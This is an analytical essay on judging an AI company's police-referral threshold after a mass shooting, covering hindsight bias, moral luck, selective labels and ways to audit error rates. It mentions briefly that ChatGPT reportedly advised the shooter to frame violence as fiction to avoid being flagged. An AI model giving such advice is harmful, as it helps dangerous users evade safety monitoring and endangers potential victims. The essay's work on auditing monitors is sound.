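Hedden considers the objection that a perfectly rational person would always know what the evidence supports and so would learn nothing from the outcome. He replies with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem, then hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99% of people commit subtle errors without noticing. It would be unreasonable for her to be certain of the proof, even though it is correct. In any case, reviewers and jurors are not flawless, so the objection gives them no reason to ignore the outcome.

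The law professor Chris William Sanchirico, in *Finding Error* (2003), distinguished between using an outcome to revise one's view of someone else's estimate and misjudging one's own. Hedden and Dorst, in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* (2021), generalized the idea, arguing that nearly everything we learn about the world is also evidence about what it was rational to think.

The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the argument to people's memories of their own forecasts. If you trust your judgment but aren't sure whether you gave an event a 50% or a 70% chance, the fact that it happened is a reason to think you said 70%. One reader of the LessWrong copy objected that this replaces the original probability with one based on later information. The objection seems to miss the point, since only the guess about the original number changes. But an investigator who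 wrote "5% risk" in the case notes in June doesn't have to guess, so the argument gives no reason to remember a higher number.

### How far the defense goes

Hedden admits that people can shift their estimates too much, or for bad reasons, such as wanting closure or protecting their self-esteem. Hughes similarly replies in *Evidence and Bias* that even if an outcome is evidence about the earlier evidence, people may systematically give it too much weight. The argument establishes that the right shift is often greater than zero, but not that people's actual shifts are the right size.

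Hedden's first reason also does not apply to some experiments. Baron and Hershey point out that Fischhoff's students had all read the same passage, so nobody had extra information that the outcome could reveal. Hedden's second reason could still apply, since a student may be unsure which conclusions a short passage supports.

Hedden's argument does not justify outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students rated a roulette gamble lower when it lost, even though they already knew the odds and so had learned nothing from the result about the evidence or how to read it. Pezzo (2018) found that the outcome also changed how people rated a social worker's decision not to report suspected abuse, and none of the three explanations Pezzo tested accounted for most of the effect.

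Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to show directly that the shift in probability is an error. Their participants read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Among 169 people who each read one version, those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and that Ms. Russel should have been more aware of the risk. Another 84 people read both versions, with a different farmer in each. About 80% of them rated a flood equally likely in both, to within five percentage points.

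Kneer and Skoczeń infer that people don't really think an outcome should affect such estimates, and that those who saw only the flood were making a mistake. But Hedden could accept the result. Participants who read both versions knew the two farmers had identical evidence, so that evidence could not have pointed more strongly to a flood in one case than in the other. A perfectly rational reader would also give both the same estimate.

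For this reason, the experiments can't show exactly how much of a critic's change of mind is justified. Hedden worries that efforts to remove hindsight bias from trials may make verdicts less accurate. That is a real danger when jurors see only a thin summary of what the defendant knew, but a much smaller one when they have the full file and reliable figures on how similar cases turned out.

### What one tragedy shows about a threshold

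A death can be strong evidence about one file but weak evidence about the company's threshold. In the invented example, users whom employees reviewed but did not refer carry out an average of six attacks a year under threshold A and three under threshold B.

Suppose an outsider doesn't know whether the company uses threshold A or B, and reads about one such attack. If attacks are independent and m are expected each year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−m). Dividing this chance under A by the chance under B gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the outsider should multiply the odds of A over B after reading the news.

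| Size of the system | Expected misses under A and B | Chance of at least one under A | Chance of at least one under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 6 and 3 | 99.8% | 95.0% | 1.05 |
| One tenth | 0.6 and 0.3 | 45.1% | 25.9% | 1.74 |
| One hundredth | 0.06 and 0.03 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.97 |

In the full-sized system, such an attack is almost certain under either threshold, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it. Someone who thought A and B equally likely should now put the chance of A at 51%. In a system a hundredth the size, the same news would raise it to 66%. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, however small the system, because A leads to only twice as many of these misses as B.

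The public hears of a miss only if someone connects the attacker with a chatbot account, so it may learn more from a headline than the first row suggests. If someone makes that connection for one miss in ten, the public should expect to hear of 0.6 cases a year under A and 0.3 under B, and the second row applies.

The ratio only helps an outsider work out which threshold the company uses, not whether that threshold is wrong. If the police stop only one reported attacker in four, A is the better of the two thresholds, and the outsider would then have slightly more reason to think that the company had chosen well.

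A full count of such misses is far more informative than the news that at least one occurred.

| Misses in the year | Chance under A | Chance under B | What the count favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1.5% | 14.9% | B, by 10 to 1 |
| Exactly 3 | 8.9% | 22.4% | B, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Exactly 6 | 16.1% | 5.0% | A, by 3.2 to 1 |
| Exactly 9 | 6.9% | 0.3% | A, by about 25 to 1 |

Exactly one such miss all year would be fairly strong evidence that the company used the looser threshold, B. A newspaper reader who knows of one case therefore can't tell which threshold the evidence favors without knowing how many others there were.

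The company already knows its own threshold, but it can use the count of misses to check its estimates of risk. If it expected six misses in a year and found fifteen, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a count that high should happen less than once in 500 years. More probably, its reviewers were badly underestimating the risk from users they did not refer.

### Failures that should almost never happen

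One miss can be strong evidence against a policy that should hardly ever fail. Suppose a company says it refers every user who names a real victim, a weapon and a date, and that it expects to overlook such a user only once in a hundred years. A critic suspects its reviewers are careless enough to overlook one every other year. Then a man who told the chatbot all three kills his neighbor, and the company admits employees had read his messages.

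The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 1% if the company is right and 39% if the critic is right, so a failure favors the critic by a likelihood ratio of about 40. Someone who had thought the company was ten times as likely to be right as the critic should now think the critic is about four times as likely to be right as the company. Refusing to change one's mind for fear of hindsight bias would also be a mistake.

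The evidence is strong because the company's claim and the critic's lead to very different predictions. At least one attack is almost equally likely under thresholds A and B, so the same kind of news does little to distinguish them.

The Tumbler Ridge attack is therefore strong evidence against OpenAI's rule, or how employees applied it, only if the June file contained the kind of credible threat that the families allege. Almost any sensible policy would require employees to report such a threat.

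### A fault that existed before the crash

An investigation can provide better evidence than this arithmetic because it may uncover a fault that existed before anyone was hurt. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

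The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at about 44 miles an hour. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it did not predict that she would be directly in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the next second, which it called "action suppression". Whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the second began. By the time it ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision,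 and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB accepted that a short delay to avoid false alarms "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because errors are normal in a system under development. It mainly criticized Uber for having too few other protections if the software got something wrong. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched this off because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had a camera pointed at her seat, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos.

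The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

The NTSB investigators knew about the death, so hindsight could have affected their judgment. But their criticism of Uber rests largely on facts that were available before the crash. Uber's cars had traveled that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. Uber trained operators for this, yet its software could not predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk. Researchers had also known for decades that people are bad at watching for the rare failures of a reliable machine. A safety engineer could have made the same criticisms the day before the crash, but without the death, the NTSB would probably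 never have examined the design.

Uber's later changes show that it could have kept Volvo's emergency braking on as a backup with little disruption to the rest of the system. It changed the frequency of its own radar so that the braking could stay on. Volvo's simulations suggested that its braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

A company that waits for stronger evidence before calling the police needs a backup in case it is wrong about a user. OpenAI's backup was its system for spotting banned users who return. Investigators could check how often OpenAI had tested that system before February 2026 and how many returning users it had missed. If OpenAI knew that banned users easily got back in, relying on the ban was a mistake, even if the decision not to call the police was reasonable.

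### Bad luck and blame

Earlier in the same trip, Uber's operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. If the second lap had also ended without a crash, the public would not have heard of her.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams drew attention to a conflict between two ideas that both seem right. One is that people are responsible only for what they can control. The other is that a drunk driver who kills a child deserves more blame than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, although the only difference between them is whether a child stepped into the road.

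In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery tested whether people hold the second idea. In their story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while they answer the phone. Anna comes back to find her son dead in the water, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In the first experiment, 196 people read about only one of the mothers, and in the second, 95 people read about both.

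| Judgment | Effect of the death on people who read one story (d) | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 89% |
| How much blame she deserves | 0.39 | 87% |
| Whether it was permissible | 0.26 (not significant) | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 64% |

Most people seem to think that the child's death should not affect how wrong the mother's choice was, but they can't apply this principle reliably when they see only one story, as they nearly always do after a real tragedy.

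In a further experiment with 566 people, those who read that the boy died put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was fine. They didn't think Anna had known or believed any more about the danger than Beth had, but they were more likely to say that Anna should have believed an accident was probable, which is roughly what negligence means. Critics who accept that OpenAI's reviewers didn't foresee the attack, but insist that they should have, may be making the same error.

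Researchers disagree about how much blame depends on the result. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, summarize experiments by Fiery Cushman in which judgments of wrongness depended mainly on what a person wanted and believed, while blame and punishment depended much more on the result. In Kneer and Machery's experiments, blame was more like wrongness and depended less on the result. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story, most people who compared the two farmers blamed them equally, but the average blame still differed noticeably (d = 0.49).

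The punishment people want clearly depends on the outcome. Even among people who compared the two farmers, only 49% wanted the same punishment for both. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) found that people favored severe punishment only when someone had been negligent and the result was bad.

Kneer and Machery conclude that there is no real puzzle of moral luck, since most people who think about it don't share the intuition behind it. But a survey can't settle whether that majority is right. According to *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, theorists of criminal law still disagree about the question, and some hold that a person who recklessly risks a death is exactly as blameworthy as one who recklessly causes it.

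Baron and Hershey give a practical reason to punish by results anyway. Courts often can't find out what someone knew, so a severe harm may be the best available evidence of how careless they were, and a simple rule sets a clearer precedent. This seems sensible for a driver who left no record of what she was thinking, but it is less convincing for a company that keeps the flagged messages and its reviewers' notes, because a court can read them.

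Only people who have suffered harm need compensation, so a company could owe the Tumbler Ridge families a great deal for a negligent decision and owe nothing for an equally negligent one that harmed no one.

If another AI company had the same reporting criteria as OpenAI in June 2025, read a similar file and did not report the user, its decision was as good or as bad as OpenAI's, even if that user never hurt anyone. Punishing only the company whose user killed people would leave the same threshold in place at the other company. A regulator that thinks OpenAI's threshold was wrong should therefore examine other AI companies' thresholds without waiting for one of their users to attack someone.

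## How can a threshold's error rates be measured when most outcomes stay unseen?

A regulator who wants to check a company's threshold before anyone dies needs its error rates. These are the share of dangerous users the company fails to refer to the police and the share of harmless users it does refer. Hospitals can calculate similar figures for a medical alarm because nearly every patient's outcome is recorded. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had done well in internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while alerting on 18% of patients. An AI company can't easily produce such figures for police referrals because it never learns what most of the users it assessed went on to do.

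### What the company doesn't see

A killer the company missed may become national news, but a false alarm usually stays private. If officers visit the fired man and leave after he shows them his short story, he is unlikely to tell a newspaper that the police suspected him of planning a murder, and the police may never tell the company how the visit went.

Possible false alarms occasionally become public. Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, describes a user whom Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported to the San Francisco police in August. He had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claiming to own an AR-15 and suggesting that he had Amodei "in his sights". He told the San Francisco Standard that he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. The newspaper drew on a police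 report, and without it the public might never have heard of the referral.

He may well have been joking, but a man who had been serious and then lost his nerve would probably say the same. A referral that prevents an attack looks like a false alarm, because in both cases nothing happens. In the invented year of monitoring, four of the 200 users referred under threshold A were future attackers, and the police stopped one of them. The company would see three attacks and 197 users who did nothing, and could not tell which of the 197 would have killed someone. Each attack the police prevent lowers the monitor's apparent positive predictive value, which would have been zero if they had stopped all four.

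The outcomes of dismissed cases are even harder to learn. The police may look into the 200, but nobody has a reason to check on the other 9,800 users, whose accounts reviewers read and dismissed. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants one.

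Six of the 9,800 dismissed users in the example were future attackers. If the company treats every user it hears nothing more about as harmless, it will record some or all of the six as correct dismissals. It may then train its next classifier on those records, which would teach the classifier to give low scores to the kind of conversation it should flag.

### How visible errors move the threshold

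A company that counts only the errors it hears about will drift away from the right threshold, even if its staff apply the decision rule conscientiously. The rule compares the harm that a referral can be expected to prevent, pqB, with the expected harm of a needless one, (1 − p)C. Let m be the share of attacks that the company hears about, and f the share of needless referrals. Going by what it can see, the company will refer a user whenever

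p × m × qB > (1 − p) × f × C

The company therefore starts referring people at f/m times the correct odds. With the values used earlier, the correct odds are 1 to 250, a threshold of about 0.4%. If the company hears about one attack in ten but only one needless referral in a hundred, it will start referring people at odds of 1 to 2,500, or about 0.04%, and will send the police to people with as little as a tenth of the risk that would justify a visit.

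The threshold would probably drift downward in steps, since a killing can lead a company to loosen its criteria overnight, and few events create as much pressure to tighten them. It can also drift upward, because if nobody has ever connected an attacker with the company's chatbot, m is zero and no referral seems worth making.

### Following up dismissed users

The most direct way to find unseen misses is to draw a random sample of the dismissed accounts, wait a year and check what the users did. The sample has to be random because reviewers who chose the files would pick the ones that still worried them and learn little about the rest. An independent body could match names against court records, so that the company would not have to receive anyone's criminal history.

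Attacks are so rare that most samples will contain none. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for such cases. If each user has a risk p, the chance of seeing no attacks among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if we see no attacks among n users, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n.

Suppose the company follows up 500 of the 9,800 dismissed users and finds no attackers. The upper limit on the group's attacker rate is then 3/500, or 0.6%. That is above the 0.4% threshold, so the company couldn't rule out that it should have referred the entire group. It would need to follow up 750 users without finding an attacker to lower the limit to 0.4%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. But with six attackers among the 9,800, a sample of 3,000 has an 89% chance of including at least one, and a single attacker raises the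 limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of users followed up.

The company also cares most about the accounts just below its threshold, and an average over all dismissed users doesn't show the rate of attackers among them. In the example, the 1,800 accounts between thresholds A and B include three attackers, and the remaining 8,000 include the other three. It makes sense to sample the 1,800 more heavily and correct for this when estimating the total.

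Even following up all 1,800 accounts would not settle whether to refer them. Three attackers among 1,800 is 0.17%, but chance could easily have produced one or six, and the 95% range runs from about 0.03% to 0.5%. The true risk could therefore be above 0.4%, which would justify referring the group even if the police stop only one attacker in four, or below 0.1%, which would not justify it even if they stop every attacker. Ten years of similar results, with 30 attackers among 18,000 accounts, would narrow the range to 0.11% to 0.24%, but the company would have replaced its chatbot and classifiers several times by then.

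Accounts that the software never flagged are even harder to check. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account may have been one of them. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that Mark Follman of Mother Jones asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged that account, and that the company declined to answer. If the systems did flag it, the failure came later, perhaps with a reviewer, and a sample of dismissed cases might turn up others like it. Otherwise, finding similar accounts would require sampling those that were never flagged.

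On this second account, according to Vennavally-Rao, ChatGPT advised the shooter to disguise violence as fiction so that it would "never get flagged again". The reviewers in June therefore could not have seen the exchange, but it means that the unflagged accounts may include people who have learned how to avoid being flagged.

In the example, a random sample of 10,000 accounts that no reviewer had seen would have about one chance in a thousand of including any of the ten attackers. If it included none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the share of attackers, which would allow for about 30,000 attackers among 100 million users.

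Someone would also have to read private conversations that had given no cause for concern. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, University of Ottawa professor Michael Geist says that people would be reluctant to have Google actively monitor and report on their emails, and that he sees no significant difference with chatbots. The commentator Amber Mac disagrees, because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Mac's point is a stronger reason to check what a chatbot tells people who are already talking about violence than to read everyone else's chats.

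Reviewing a small sample of unflagged conversations could still be worth the intrusion if the company looked for something more common than attackers. It could count how often the software fails to flag a message it should, such as a detailed threat framed as fiction.

### Asking a second reviewer

Blind second review gives results within days. The company mixes dismissed files with referred ones, removes the first reviewer's decisions and gives the files to a second reviewer. A reviewer who knew that colleagues had dismissed every file might defer to them or look too hard for mistakes. Hindsight can't affect the answers as long as the company leaves out cases whose outcome is known.

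Suppose second reviewers read 980 of the dismissed files, a tenth of the total, and would refer 20 of them. At that rate, they would refer about 200 of all the dismissed accounts, as many as the company originally referred. Whether the police hear about a user would then depend heavily on which employee opened the file, and the company would have learned this without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

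Disagreement between reviewers would not show which one was right, and two people with the same training can agree and both be wrong. A language model would be a cheap second reader, but it isn't an obvious solution. Fazl Barez, who researches AI safety at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't "reliably" determine whether a conversation is purely hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. He gave the example of a novelist working out a murder plot, whom a low threshold could wrongly flag. Human reviewers may not judge the novelist much better, but at least their mistakes may differ from the software's.

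### Trying new criteria on old files

When a company changes its criteria, it can apply the old and new versions to the same batch of past cases. Most cases will get the same result from both, and the ones that don't are the marginal referrals. In the example, before it refers anyone else to the police, the company would learn that threshold B adds 1,800 referrals.

The company could then find out what those 1,800 users had done in the meantime. Because it had never referred them, its referrals could not have prevented any attacks by them. A year without an attack is therefore better evidence that these users were harmless than it would be for people the police had visited.

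Canada's government asked OpenAI for a review of this kind in March 2026. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon told Altman he wanted the company to go back through every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer each one to the RCMP. In a statement carried by radio station CKOM, Solomon said the review would determine whether "additional incidents" that met the new standards "were missed".

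Solomon said that Altman had agreed and that the reassessments were already underway. But OpenAI wouldn't comment on the request to Osman, and its spokesperson did not specifically confirm the retroactive review to BetaKit.

Nine months later, neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have published any results. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was examining the company's procedures, and OpenAI had promised the government a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders. Neither the examination nor the report would necessarily include the most useful number from the review, which is how many other accounts, like the June account, OpenAI had dismissed under the old criteria but would refer under the new ones.

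The number would need careful reading because Solomon asked only for misses. Employees who reopen old files a month after a massacre, knowing that a minister is waiting to hear what they missed, have a strong reason to refer borderline cases. A fairer test would include some cases that OpenAI had already referred, without identifying them, to see whether reviewers would refer them again. It would also leave out the shooter's account, which reviewers would recognize. Because the request covered only flagged messages, the review could not find people the software had failed to flag.

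### Counting arrests and confirmed plans

A company can get more data by tracking an outcome more common than an attack. Suppose 36 of the 1,800 marginal users (2%) are charged with a violent crime within a year. The 95% range is then about 1.4% to 2.8%, proportionally much narrower than the range for attackers.

But most violent crime is nothing like the attack in Tumbler Ridge, and a threshold tuned to arrests might mainly flag men who get into fights. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "proxy displacement" for treating something easy to measure as if it were the thing that matters, without evidence that the two are correlated. In one of their cases, a health program used patients' costs to estimate their medical needs, and so enrolled too few Black patients. Tuning a monitor to arrests could distort it similarly, because arrests depend on where the police patrol and whom they suspect.

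A referral can also cause an arrest. Officers who search the fired man's home may find drugs or an illegal gun and arrest him for that. If the company then compares arrests among referred and dismissed users, its monitor will look more accurate than it is, and could look accurate even if it had picked people at random.

Confirmed plans are closer to what a referral is meant to find. The police could record whether the user had chosen a target, obtained a weapon or made other preparations, and outside experts could judge those records against a written standard. A prevented attack would then count as a hit, which would solve the problem of the 197 users who did nothing.

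But whether anyone confirms a plan depends on how hard they look. In October 2026, eight months after the Tumbler Ridge attack, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with the shooter to plan it. Investigators will put that much work into a case with eight dead, but probably not into a flagged account whose owner has harmed nobody. Some cases, like that of the Brazilian farmer with the rope and the unlabeled bottles, stay unclear even after a search. Reporting these as unresolved would be more honest than counting them as hits or false alarms.

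None of this measures how often a referral prevents violence. The company could estimate that by copying the Pennsylvania study of psychiatric hospitalization, which used differences in how readily doctors commit patients. If files go to reviewers at random, users whose reviewers refer more readily should be as dangerous, on average, as other users. Fewer violent crimes among them would suggest that referring borderline cases helps. The comparison needs a great many files and must exclude arrests that result directly from the referral, but nobody has to withhold a referral on purpose.

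### Net benefit

Once a company has estimated a monitor's hits and false alarms, it needs a way to weigh them against each other. Overall accuracy is useless for this, because a monitor that never referred anyone would still classify 99.99998% of the users in the example correctly.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a better measure in 2006, for comparing medical tests and prediction models. It is called net benefit:

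net benefit = hits − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

Vickers and Elkin also divide by the number of people assessed, which doesn't affect the ranking when the thresholds apply to the same population. The fraction t / (1 − t) is the weight of a false alarm relative to a hit. Someone who would refer a user with a 0.4% risk accepts about 250 needless referrals for each attacker, so each false alarm subtracts about 1/250 of a hit.

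Threshold A has 4 hits and 196 false alarms. At t = 0.4%, its net benefit is 4 − 196/250, or about 3.2. Threshold B has 7 hits and 1,993 false alarms, so its net benefit is 7 − 1,993/250, or about −1.0. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero. The table also includes other values of t and the option of referring all 10,000 accounts that reach human review.

| Threshold t | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of referring everyone reviewed |
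|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 3.9 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.4% | 3.2 | -1.0 | -30.1 |
| 2% | 0.0 | -33.7 | -193.9 |

The order of A and B reverses at a t of about 0.17%, the share of attackers among the marginal referrals. Since the ranking depends on how bad each kind of error is assumed to be, a company should publish its t before it sees the audit. Otherwise it can choose a value that ranks its existing policy higher. The first row also shows that a company whose t had drifted from 0.4% to 0.04%, as described earlier, would switch from A to B and count this as an improvement.

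The hits in the formula are users who would have attacked without a referral. A company can't observe their number directly, so the net benefit is uncertain too. If follow-up of the 1,800 marginal accounts only narrows the share of such users to between 0.03% and 0.5%, then at t = 0.4% the net benefit of B could be anywhere from about −3.4 to 4.8. A's score of 3.2 lies inside that range, so B could be better or worse than A.

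### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's one public figure on police referrals, "over 200" in the third quarter of 2026, is not enough to calculate a net benefit because it is a rough total that doesn't separate hits from false alarms. Rijo notes that OpenAI also left out which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, and how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals, let alone better ones.

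OpenAI publishes more exact numbers on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests for user data, but governments sent those to OpenAI, so they aren't referrals.

The child safety figures show how little can be learned from even an exact count. OpenAI filed 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, so the number rose by 69% in a year. The cause could be more abuse, more users, better software or a lower threshold. OpenAI also says it may submit several reports about the same user, so the number of people reported is unknown. The 200 referrals could also include several about the same person.

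In February 2026 O'Leary promised to work toward "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The next step is the Community Safety Report, which OpenAI plans to publish every six months. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to contain "relevant data" and anonymized examples, but according to Rijo the company hasn't said which measures it will include and has promised only "meaningful findings". Examples that OpenAI picks itself will tend to be its successes, so it could instead draw some at random from all its referrals.

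Four additions would make the report far more useful for judging the threshold:

- the number of people, as well as accounts, that OpenAI flagged, reviewed and referred, with the date of every change in the criteria
- what the police found in each group of referrals, including how many cases are unresolved and how often the police never replied
- the share of dismissed files that a blind second reviewer would have referred
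- the results of the review that Solomon requested

OpenAI could release all of these without helping anyone evade the monitor, because none of them reveals what triggers a flag.

Comparable figures from other AI companies are hard to find, and the public learned of Anthropic's referral in San Francisco from a newspaper. If OpenAI publishes its error rates and its competitors don't, OpenAI will look like the company with the most errors. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every company.

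## How should a review after a tragedy be run?

Even a company that measures its error rates carefully may have to explain why it did not report someone who later killed people. The people who review that decision will know the outcome, which can distort their judgment. Researchers have tested several ways to prevent this, and the easiest have mostly failed.

### Warnings

Telling people about hindsight bias and asking them to ignore the outcome made almost no difference in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge trial. Gordon's survey of research up to 2014 lists many other remedies that failed, including paying people for accurate answers, urging them to try harder, telling them they would have to account for their judgments, and explaining the bias to them in detail. Two studies found that deciding as a group didn't help either, so using a review board instead of a single reviewer may not reduce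 the bias.

The wording of a warning about hindsight bias may matter. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes an experiment by Clarkson and colleagues in which mock jurors judged an auditor. A short definition of hindsight bias had no effect on the jurors, but a longer version worked. It explained what the jurors knew that the auditor could not have known, and said that using such information was unfair.

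Conklin suspected that most warnings about hindsight bias come too late, after people have fitted the facts to the outcome. Conklin tested this by giving 132 people recruited online one of two short cases. In one, a group held a provocative political rally and someone who attended it killed two politicians. In the other, a practical joke injured an elderly person. Half the participants first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know happened. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% among those who did not.

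This is promising, but Conklin had no group that estimated the risk without knowing the outcome. If such a group had estimated 50%, the warning would have made people guess too low, and if it had estimated 30%, some bias would have remained. People may also simply guess lower after reading that others guess too high. Still, a warning is easy to give, so a review might as well begin with one.

### Arguing for what didn't happen

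Asking people to argue for outcomes that did not occur works better. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues reduced the bias among clinicians by asking them to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis, including those that turned out to be wrong. According to Gordon, this method has reduced the bias more consistently than any other change in how people approach the task, though it doesn't eliminate the bias. People have to write the reasons down and keep the list short, because a long list can backfire.

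The technique failed in the one study that tried it on professional judges. The researchers suggested that judges, who spend their careers reasoning backward from known results, may be unwilling to consider hypothetical alternatives. But another exercise in the same study did work. The judges were evaluating an auditor who had wrongly given a company a good report, and some of them first listed everyone who would have been harmed if the auditor had wrongly given it a bad one. The outcome did not affect these judges' ratings.

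For a decision not to call the police, the list would include harmless users whom officers would have visited. One study is weak evidence, and a reviewer who thinks only about those users could become biased in the company's favor. But the exercise makes reviewers consider the choice the employees faced, without having to pretend that the attack did not happen.

### Keeping the outcome from the people who judge

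Some legal scholars would prefer to split trials so that jurors first decide whether the defendant was careful enough, and hear about the injury only if they decide the defendant was not. Courts often try liability separately from damages, but when Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995, no court had split a trial to hide the outcome.

Defendants win more often in split trials, but according to Conklin, studies of whether splitting reduces hindsight bias have had mixed results. Jurors can guess from the fact that there is a trial that someone got hurt, and they may see the plaintiff in a neck brace. Gordon cites some evidence that knowing vaguely that something went wrong biases people less than knowing the details. But the lawyers who choose the evidence know the details and tend to select facts that fit them, so jurors can pick up some of the lawyers' hindsight even if nobody mentions the injury.

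Blinded experts are sometimes suggested as another remedy, but the best-known experiment on them measured their effect on jurors, not on hindsight bias. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial. In some versions, a medical expert had reviewed the case without knowing which side wanted the opinion. Jurors found the blinded experts significantly more credible, according to MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation*. A follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, also found very large effects on jury deliberations.

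This kind of blinding removes an expert's loyalty to whoever is paying, but an expert who knows the patient died is still prone to hindsight bias. The experiments also measured how persuasive the experts were, which doesn't show whether they were right.

Gordon proposes hiding the outcome from experts with a procedure modeled on a police lineup. A court gives the expert several cases and asks which, if any, involved negligence. The expert may suspect that one case ended badly but doesn't know which. Gordon doesn't test the idea. It suits a company with thousands of similar files better than most courts, which would have to invent the other cases.

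### When the software was right

OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account, and employees then decided against a referral. A jury might judge them more harshly because of the flag. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge a radiologist in a similar position.

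The researchers asked members of the public to act as jurors. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and another group of 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Within each group, chance determined which of five versions a participant read. The participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family:

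| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

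The radiologist looked considerably worse for overruling a correct AI flag than for missing the same abnormality without AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, its miss did not significantly help or hurt the radiologist.

In the brain bleed case, when participants learned that half of the AI's flags are false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for overruling it fell by 24 points, to about the level without AI. For cancer, disclosing the error rates lowered the share by less than 6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people reading each version. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two conditions and their outcomes as differing in severity. Bernstein attributes the overall pattern to people's tendency to think of AI as "magic" until they hear that it makes mistakes.

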